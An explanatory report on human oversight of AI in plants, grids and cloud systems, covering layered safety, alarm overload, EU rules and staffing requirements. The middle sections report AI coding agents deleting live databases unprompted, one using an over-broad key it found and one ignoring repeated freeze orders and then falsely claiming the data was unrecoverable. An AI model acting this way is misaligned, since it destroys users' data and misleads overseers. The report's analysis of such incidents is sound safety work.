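A factory robot can work near people because a separate safety function stops the arm, whatever the planning software does. Refineries and chemical plants apply the same principle on a larger scale by keeping ordinary control, human operators and emergency shutdown in separate layers. Companies now use AI in some of these layers but normally keep it out of the shutdown system. Cloud services often have no equivalent, and AI agents have deleted live databases on them.

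### The layers of a plant

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by heating it, so the lighter components boil off and the heavier ones collect at the bottom. In the *basic control* layer, control loops keep the liquid level, temperature, pressure and flow at their *set points*, the values operators want.

Above this layer, operators watch displays in a control room, change set points and respond to alarms. A *safety instrumented system* is separate from both and usually has its own sensors, controller and valves. If the pressure in the column passes a fixed limit, the system shuts off the heat, even if an operator is trying to keep the column running.

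This arrangement works well only if the layers fail independently. Suppose basic control lets the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years, operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The column then has an accident about once in 10,000 years. But if the same AI model ran both basic control and the safety system, one misreading of the column could make both fail. In the worst case, only the operators could prevent an accident, and accidents would happen about once in 100 years.

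Tests provide little evidence about rare failures, which is another reason to keep learned models out of the safety system. The same reason applies to a robot's safety function.

Elsewhere in the plant, AI's authority can vary. It can only advise, for example by predicting that a pump will fail or suggesting a new set point for an operator to enter. It can change set points itself and leave ordinary controllers to move the equipment. Or it can replace those controllers and operate the valves directly.

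### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators implemented the recommendations, and Google reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling in several data centres under the operators' supervision.

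Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It chooses the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits. Cooling Post reports that the data centre's local control system then checks the settings before applying them. Human approval every five minutes would be impractical here, as it would be for a grid operator.

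ITOps Times reports that the system has eight safety mechanisms. For example, it discards actions when its confidence is low, and operators can switch the AI off at any time, which returns the cooling to ordinary rules. Gamble and Gao say the team also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings for safety.

The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. Comparing this with the earlier 40% doesn't show whether human approval helped, because the two figures come from different systems and conditions. Both figures also cover only cooling, so if cooling uses 10% of a site's electricity, a 30% saving cuts the site's total use by 3%.

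Data Centre Magazine (2026) still calls Google's system the industry's most visible use of machine learning, though the savings it quotes date from 2016. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported smaller savings of about 9% and 13% from live tests of similar control systems at two commercial sites.

Data centre cooling is a fairly low-risk place to try AI control. A poor setting usually wastes electricity before it overheats any servers, which gives the ordinary controls time to take over.

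### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, gave its AI direct control of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, uses distillation to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes in temperature, heat supply or the incoming mixture can affect product quality and energy use, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

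This part of the plant had been difficult to automate, so operators controlled it by hand. Yokogawa's AI uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. Engineers usually do most of this training in a simulator, because trying actions on a real column could damage it.

The companies expanded the AI's role cautiously. In early 2022, it controlled the column for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) quotes a comment that people at the plant found it reduced the burden on operators. The test eventually lasted almost a year, and ENEOS Materials then agreed to adopt the AI officially (Yokogawa, 2023). The AI still controlled only one column in a much larger plant, and the operators' job at that column changed from making the adjustments to supervising them.

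Yokogawa reports that the AI eliminated products that failed to meet specifications and used 40% less steam than manual control. That comparison doesn't show how much steam a better conventional controller might have saved. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the AI is still in use. Most of the public evidence comes from Yokogawa, which sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

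A year of operation is a good test of whether the AI can cope with both summer and winter, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters. Even if nothing dangerous happened in those 8,760 hours, the 3/*n* rule excludes only failure rates above about one every four months. That evidence may be enough for a column with its own alarms and shutdown system, but it is far too weak for the shutdown system itself.

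Bainbridge's concern about fading skills applies here too. Operators who joined the plant after 2022 may never have run the column by hand for long, yet they would have to if the AI failed and the column needed to keep running. Regular practice would help, though the plant would lose some of the steam savings during each session.

### Alarm overload

AI can weaken a plant's protection even when it isn't connected to the safety system. The standard for these systems lets an operator's response to an alarm form part of a safety function, according to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Anything that takes up the operator's attention, including AI, can therefore make that function less reliable.

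The process industries have benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. These come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on industry standards:

| Measure for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms every ten minutes when the plant is stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
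| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator needs that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond.

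At that rate, alarms could fill the operator's whole hour. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. At ten minutes each, that would be two hours of work every hour. Operators can keep up only because they spend part of each ten minutes waiting for the plant to respond, and can start on another alarm while they wait. VanCamp, who works for a maker of control systems, accepts that the targets need more research on how operators perform.

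An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, showed how far a real emergency can exceed these limits. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the plant, and for several hours alarms reached the operators about every two or three seconds. They failed to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid, and it overfilled, which led to the explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Handling those alarms at ten minutes each would have taken about 46 hours.

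HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other causes besides the alarms: a valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, displays that gave operators no overview, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to notice these problems, but the control system would still have shown the valve as open.

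#### How AI alerts can cost more attention than they save

Suppose a company installs an AI tool that detects early signs of faults, so that operators can spend two fewer hours a day on routine checks. The tool tests 500 instruments once an hour, which makes 12,000 tests a day, and 1% of those tests raise a false alert. Real faults occur once a day on average, and the tool catches 90% of them.

The operators then receive about 120 false alerts a day and roughly one real one. If each takes three minutes to check, they spend six hours a day on alerts to save two hours, a net loss of four, even though the tool is right 99% of the time. To break even, it could raise at most 40 alerts a day, or about one false alert per 300 tests.

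The tool also adds five alerts an hour to the alarms operators already receive. If they had four an hour before, they now have nine, above the target of six. Only about one AI alert in 130 is real, so operators will probably learn to dismiss these alerts, including the real ones.

A less sensitive tool would raise fewer false alerts but miss more faults. It may be better to change who reviews some alerts and when. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises that every alarm should have a defined response, and a message that a pump looks slightly unusual often has none. Such messages can go to a maintenance engineer, who can review them together the next morning.

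AI could also reduce the number of alarms. When a pump stops unexpectedly, an operator may get separate alarms for the pump, the low flow and the low pressure. A tool that combines them into one alarm gives the operator less to check, as long as it doesn't hide an unrelated fault that happens at the same time.

### How an AI agent changes a live system

Cloud companies also use alerts, and some of their customers now let AI agents respond to these alerts. An agent reads error messages, logs and code to work out what is wrong. It then chooses a remedy and sends a command to the cloud platform, along with a digital key that shows what the agent is allowed to do. The platform checks whether the key allows the command, but usually not whether the command makes sense. Unless someone has added an approval step, the platform carries out an allowed command immediately.

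In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explained the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). According to the company, the agent was working on an unrelated problem and chose deletion as a step towards fixing it, though nobody had told it to delete anything. It found a key on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered keys for a single project. It then used an older route into Railway's system, which carried out deletions at once. A person who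 deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

The agent's bad choice led to an outage because the key gave broad access and deletion was instant. Railway accepts that its design made it too easy to create a key with more access than the work needed. It later recovered all the data and added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

Even a supervisor watching every command would have struggled to stop this deletion within nine seconds. A delay before permanent deletion gives people two days to intervene, and it causes little disruption because deleting data is rarely urgent. Physical plants can't always use this remedy, because operators can't reverse damage such as a ruptured vessel.

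### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent wrote and ran the software from Lemkin's requests in ordinary language. Lemkin told it to stop making changes and repeated this 11 times in capital letters, according to SaaStr. But the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

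Just before the deletion, the agent received empty results from the database. It later described its behaviour as panic, according to Fortune (2025). This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a convincing but false explanation of its actions. The agent also wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin believed this at first, then tried anyway and got the data back.

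Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating each app's development database from its live one, and worked on a mode for discussing plans with the agent without letting it change anything. In new apps, changes go to the development database first, and developers must then move them to the live one themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

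The Stack was more sceptical of Lemkin's part in the incident. Lemkin hadn't published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and Replit's introductory documentation already explained how to restore an earlier version. SaaStr accepted some of the blame because it had never considered that the test version and the live version might share a database.

The model was clearly at fault for ignoring the instructions and giving false information about recovery, but the permissions mattered more. They gave an agent that was still developing the app full access to live data, so any serious mistake could destroy that data. The quality of the model might have affected only how soon such a mistake happened.

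There was no approval step, although Lemkin thought there was one. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and Replit's software didn't enforce it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Lemkin appeared to have causal power but lacked it. SaaStr doubted that the planned discussion mode would fully solve this, since a user could still leave it while a freeze was supposed to be in force.

### The Amazon interruption of December 2025

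In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people gave this account to the Financial Times, which published it in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

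Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. A second person would normally have to approve changes like this, but the engineers hadn't required it.

Amazon blames the interruption on a user's mistake in setting up access controls. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

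Both accounts can be true, because the permissions explain how the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to. Amazon's comparison with other tools is only partly convincing, because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that command into it, whereas an agent can choose deletion when nobody expected it. The same broad permissions are therefore riskier for an agent.

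It is harder to say how badly the model performed, because engineers often delete and rebuild test environments as a normal repair, and Amazon hasn't published the agent's instructions or what information it had about the service. The evidence points more clearly to the permissions and the missing review. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The newspaper's sources also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. Neither disruption was close in scale to the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took many customers' websites and apps offline.

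#### When a person carries out bad advice

Requiring a person to make the change doesn't help much if that person relies on wrong information. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an engineer in that incident followed incorrect advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

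According to Amazon, the agent didn't change anything itself, so tighter permissions for it wouldn't have prevented the failure. The engineer needed to know where the advice came from and whether it was still correct. An agent could show the date of each page it uses, which an engineer could check in seconds, but testing the advice properly would take longer.

Other evidence suggests a wider problem. An internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the failures. A senior executive told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

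### Why there is no confirmed case of physical damage

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case from this year in which an AI system's own decisions physically damaged a power station, a water plant or a factory. This does not count attacks in which people use AI to break into a plant, because in those cases the AI does what the attacker wants.

The absence of such incidents is mildly reassuring, but it could have several explanations. Most AI in these industries still only advises, so it has had few chances to cause damage directly. Where AI does have control, alarms and shutdown systems may have stopped its mistakes from causing damage. In that case, the absence would be evidence that the plant's safeguards work, but not that the AI is reliable.

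Some cases may also go unrecognised. If an operator follows bad advice from an AI tool and damages a pump, the maintenance record may mention only the operator or the pump. Companies may keep such incidents to themselves, especially when nobody is hurt. Amazon's deleted reference shows how easily an internal document can omit the role of AI, even at a company with detailed records.

If AI directly controlled equipment at 50 plants for a year with no reported damage, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only rates above 6% damaging incidents per plant per year, assuming every incident became public. If only one in five did, the limit would rise to 30%. The real limit can't be calculated because nobody has published a reliable count of such plants or of how many incidents go unreported.

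Plants could produce better evidence by recording every set point that AI changes or recommends, every time an operator overrules the AI, and every time the safety system activates. A rise in emergency shutdowns after a plant installs AI would be a warning long before anything broke.

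## What the rules require and how far they slow deployment

The plants and cloud companies in the last section mostly chose their own safeguards. Elsewhere, regulators decide how much human oversight a machine needs. Some rules only require that a person be able to oversee the machine. Others require a qualified person to be on duty, and a few require a person to approve each action. Only the approval rules keep a human in the loop, though people sometimes use that phrase for all three. The three kinds of rules slow deployment by very different amounts.

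Suppose software adjusts a plant's settings every five minutes, day and night, and a person needs two minutes to check each change:

| What the rule demands | Staff time each day | Delay to each change |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight must be possible | Depends on how closely the company chooses to watch | None |
| A qualified person must be on duty | 24 hours | None |
| A person must approve each change | 24 hours, including 9.6 hours of checking | At least two minutes |

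The first rule mainly affects designers, who must provide a stop button and a clear display. The second adds wage costs for every control room. The approval rule adds the same wage costs, because changes also arrive at night. It also slows every change. If each check took six minutes instead of two, one reviewer could no longer keep up.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure, which is much easier to provide for a conveyor belt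 than for a drone or a humanoid robot.

The article therefore requires that oversight be possible. It doesn't ban fully automated operation or set a minimum number of staff. A system could balance a power grid every few seconds without anyone's approval, as long as someone could monitor it and step in. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

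In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Article 14 does a lot for overseers' causal power and epistemic access but much less for their self-control. Providers have to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this problem between the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The division matters because a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how long shifts last and how many screens each person watches.

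### Which infrastructure systems the Act covers

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a *safety component* in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't have a safety function.

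The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, explains that the infrastructure category applies only if a government has designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same software at a company without that designation isn't covered. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, including these:

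| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor in a water system | Forecasts of electricity demand |
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that doesn't directly change anything |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline |
| Recognising loads too heavy for a weak bridge | Warnings of possible power cuts |

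By these examples, most AI tools now in grid control rooms would fall outside Article 14. A system that optimises cooling, like Google's, would probably fall outside it too if separate controls protected the equipment. GridOptions is harder to classify because it only advises, but its purpose is to prevent overloads.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. A supplier could reasonably describe the same product either way. The European Commission says the examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

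The Commission's reasoning about power-cut warnings is also weak, because a missing warning is more dangerous than a false one. The Commission points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage and that the tool is only one of several precautions. But FirstEnergy's alarm software didn't control any equipment either, and its failure to issue alarms in 2003 kept operators from acting while the blackout was still preventable.

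Software that runs infrastructure equipment may be harder to classify as high-risk than software that monitors it. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as parts that aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. This description fits a fire alarm better than software that runs pumps. The pump software could still qualify if its failure would endanger people, but a supplier would have grounds to dispute that classification.

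### When the requirements start

The rules for high-risk infrastructure systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment set two later dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists in Annex III. These include safety components in infrastructure, as well as AI used in areas such as employment and education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment, such as lifts and medical devices.

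The amendment removed machinery, including factory robots, from the products to which the Act's detailed requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already covered by their own sectors' laws.

If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and McCann FitzGerald adds that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If retraining counted as a significant change, a company might put off retraining a learned model that had drifted in order to keep the exemption.

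The lack of technical standards was one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the others were still in development.

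As of early December 2026, Article 14 has not applied to any infrastructure system, so it can't have slowed deployment by requiring approval steps or extra staff. Companies may have held back because they didn't know what the standards would require, but nobody seems to have measured how many did.

### Rules that put a qualified person on duty

Several older rules are stricter than Article 14 because they require trained people to be present. In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to fill their real-time operating positions with certified operators. Operators earn certification by passing an exam and keep it through further training. The requirement covers staffing, so it still allows automatic frequency control and relays that act without an operator's permission. NERC's white paper goes further and would give operators the final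 input when AI assists them, but it isn't binding.

Nuclear plants have stricter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long set a minimum crew for each shift, which for a single operating reactor has been four licensed people, two of them senior operators. One licensed person must be at the controls at all times, and nobody may operate other equipment that affects the reactor's power without a licensed operator's knowledge and consent.

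The cost of such a rule per megawatt-hour depends mostly on how much electricity the reactor produces. If each licensed operator costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), keeping four on duty all year costs $3.5 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew adds 44 cents per megawatt-hour. For a 50-megawatt reactor, the same crew adds about $9.

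This is why makers of small reactors want to share operators between reactors. The NRC has accepted a plan by one maker, NuScale, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. With 12 reactors of 50 megawatts each, the crew would cost about 56 cents a megawatt-hour. A staffing rule that hardly affects a large plant's finances can decide whether a small plant makes money, and staffing rules have the same effect on driverless cars and delivery drones.

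#### Flying with fewer pilots

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. A more ambitious idea is to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying single-pilot operations in 2021. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the agency's report, which found that equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits. The agency wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends going ahead.

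*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA, describes the difficulties with letting one pilot sleep. Pilots may already rest in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Under the new proposal, one pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes. If something went wrong during that time, that pilot would have to handle it while waking and briefing the other. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

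In one simulator test, grogginess had no visible effect on how well crews performed after an interrupted rest, but few pilots took part. Crews said they struggled to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. In another test, most participants found it hard to keep to the recovery period, and several called a fixed period unrealistic in a real emergency.

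Manufacturers also hadn't given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to support these handovers, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well the systems would work. EASA's finding therefore mostly reflects missing evidence. It doesn't show that one pilot would be more dangerous, but regulators usually expect a company that wants to remove a safeguard to prove that the change is safe, which is very hard to do for something as rare as an airliner crash.

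A regulator can also reinstate the requirement for a second person. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA ended a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft. The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) says the decision followed fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the operating conditions. Conditions that replace a second pilot protect people only while operators follow them, and compliance can be hard to check for small private aircraft.

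### The guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and partners including the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the most direct official advice on AI in physical plants. Its main recommendations include keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions and using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

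CISA is unusually firm about language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Its reason is that a model can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator who believes it may damage equipment or create a dangerous situation. The warning does not rule out using a model to summarise maintenance records or help plan repairs.

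Models have improved a lot since that advice, so false answers may now be rarer. But a company would still need to know how rare, and to check again whenever the supplier updated the model.

The guidance also recommends ways to make the human check more useful. Operators should practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. If the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. Logging the AI separately takes little effort and would help with AI incidents in plants going unrecognised.

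The document states that following it is voluntary, so a plant owner can legally ignore it unless another rule applies. It may still have influence, because an insurer or a court could ask why a company did something that nine government agencies had advised against, but there is no public measure of how many plants have changed their plans because of it.

### How long the delays are

It is easier to find out how long a process took than how much of that time was due to human oversight:

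| Case | Time | Who set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A Belgian planner reviews proposed switching | Under 15 minutes | The grid company |
| AI control of a distillation column, from first test to adoption | About a year | The plant's owner and Yokogawa |
| Google's cooling, from recommendations to direct control | About two years | Google |
| Fewer pilots on European airliners | At least five years so far | EASA |

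A fifteen-minute review is little problem for the Belgian planner, because the switching is scheduled for later. The same review would be useless for Google's cooling system, which chooses new settings every five minutes.

The AI ran the distillation column during most of its trial, so the owner received much of the benefit while collecting evidence, but airlines save nothing until EASA changes the rule. A requirement that lets a company operate under supervision while it gathers evidence therefore costs the company much less than one that forbids operation until the evidence is complete, even if both take the same number of years.

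In the first three cases, the company chose how cautiously to proceed. The cause of the delay is uncertain in all four, since nobody knows how fast the project would have gone without the human check. For example, Google's engineers spent part of the two years building a new system they would have needed anyway.

### Whether safety requirements are the main obstacle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, and that safety is a major reason. Companies have to test a system in realistic conditions and understand how it fails, which takes time even if the underlying model is very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to slow adoption too.

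One of their examples is a tool from the American company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A slower introduction might have revealed this before hospitals relied on the tool, so on this view some of the delay is worthwhile.

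The alternative explanation is that most projects get stuck earlier, on sensors, data, integration, security or liability. CISA's guidance lists many such obstacles. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats. Suppliers use their own protocols, and companies separate plant networks from office networks, so the data is hard to bring together. An AI system in the cloud may respond too slowly, and its connection gives attackers another way in. A plant with these problems couldn't use AI widely even if it removed every approval step.

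The two explanations overlap. Companies separate their networks partly for safety, and a company that fears a lawsuit may want the same evidence as a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations change slowly for reasons unrelated to safety.

Whether a requirement causes delay depends on what else is happening at the same time. Suppose a grid company spends six months preparing data, ten months connecting a tool to its systems, three months on a security review and five months on safety approval. If these steps happen one after another, the project takes 24 months, and removing the safety approval saves about a fifth of that. But if the safety team finishes its work while engineers are still connecting the tool, removing the approval saves no time.

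Companies could help settle the question by publishing the start and end dates of each step, including for abandoned projects. A list of only completed projects would be misleading because it would leave out any that never got safety approval.

The EU's rules will also let researchers compare similar companies. After 2 December 2027, for example, two water companies could use the same AI system, but the rules would cover only the one designated as a critical entity. If companies without that designation adopt such systems faster, the rules are probably slowing the others, though researchers would have to allow for size because governments are more likely to designate large operators. A rush of sales just before the deadline would also suggest that suppliers consider the requirements expensive. To test the effect of liability, researchers could check whether plants buy more readily when the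 supplier agrees to pay for accidents.

The evidence so far suggests that how far the rules slow deployment depends on what the AI does. Tools that only advise need little formal approval, yet they have also spread slowly. NESO's difficulties with switching software, for example, were problems of computing and integration. PJM's refusal to consider autonomous operation suggests that safety matters more when AI would control equipment directly. These are only a few cases, and companies may prefer to cite safety rather than admit that their data is poor.

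### Whether oversight rules can excuse bad systems

Rules can also fail by allowing too much. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on how governments should oversee algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that because the policies assume people can do this, a government can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the person checking it as the safeguard. That person then takes much of the blame when something goes wrong.

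IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

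Defenders of oversight rules can reply that oversight doesn't have to be the only safeguard. Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. A supplier also can't avoid those requirements by adding a human overseer. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, under the draft guidelines a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because the classification depends on its intended purpose. And an overseer who catches even half of a flawed system's dangerous errors makes people safer, as long as the company would have used the system either way.

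Green's objection is strongest under that last condition. If a regulator allows the system because a human is supposed to check it, the half of dangerous errors that get through would never have happened otherwise. The EU's examples for electricity grids are open to this criticism. The Commission treats a tool that warns of power cuts as low-risk partly because it doesn't act by itself and only gives the operator more options. This comes close to counting the operator as the safeguard without asking how often operators notice the tool's errors.

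Green's argument concerns courts and government agencies, where people often disagree about what the right decision was. Oversight of physical equipment is easier to test, because whether a line overloads is a matter of fact. A grid company could include a few bad switching plans in a simulation and count how many its planners reject. Article 14 requires that planners be able to reject such plans, but it doesn't explicitly require this test.

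## Ways to need less human supervision, and their limits

Oversight rules usually leave companies some freedom in how they use supervisors' time. Supervisors can approve limits in advance instead of approving each action, or review only the actions that look doubtful or dangerous. A simple backup controller can handle emergencies that develop too fast for a person to respond. Companies can also widen a system's permissions as its safety record grows, and build machines that wait safely when nobody answers.

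### Approving limits instead of actions

People can set limits in advance on what a system may do and have software check each action against those limits. The software lets actions within the limits proceed immediately and blocks the rest or sends them to a person. This saves the most time when a system takes many similar actions, because people keep the limits up to date instead of approving each action.

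Grid companies already do this with solar power. In parts of South Australia, the local network can't always carry the solar power that households export. SA Power Networks, which runs the network, gives some households an export limit that changes with conditions, so nobody has to approve each household's exports. Without the changing limit, these households could export little or no solar power. According to the company's *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report*, the limit restricts exports only in the few periods when the network is constrained.

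But limits work only if the equipment applies them. SA Power Networks' *Get your 2025 Flexible Exports compliance off to a good start* reports that about a quarter of the sites didn't meet the scheme's requirements. Its advice includes updating the inverter's software and following the manufacturer's instructions, which suggests many of the problems were ordinary installation faults.

RTE, the French grid company, uses limits for a whole area of the grid. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes a controller that covers about ten substations and acts within seconds, following set points from the layer above it. The controller can automatically reduce renewable output, which lets RTE connect more wind and solar power without strengthening the network as much, according to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure*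 (2026).

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a similar check for language-model agents on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. Before releasing a command, the software calculates whether it would overload a line, split the grid or cut off too many customers. It blocks unsafe commands and refers them to an operator, with a list of the limits they would break. In 500 trials, a program imitating an agent under attack proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the check released none. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through.

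The perfect score is limited evidence that the check is reliable, because the same grid model decided which actions were unsafe and which to block. Rafy therefore repeated the test with errors in the model. The check accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions when the load measurements were wrong by up to 20%, and 30% when the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed. The calculation also leaves out voltage, so it would have missed the danger behind the Iberian blackout.

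A wrong limit affects every action the software checks against it, while a reviewer's misjudgment affects only one. Engineers can allow for wrong limits by adding a safety margin, but this reduces capacity. Setting every line's limit 20% lower would have prevented the errors in Rafy's second test, but it would also have removed a fifth of the grid's usable capacity where the original figures were right.

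### Reviewing only some actions

With selective review, software scores each action for risk or uncertainty. Actions above a threshold wait for a person, and the rest go ahead.

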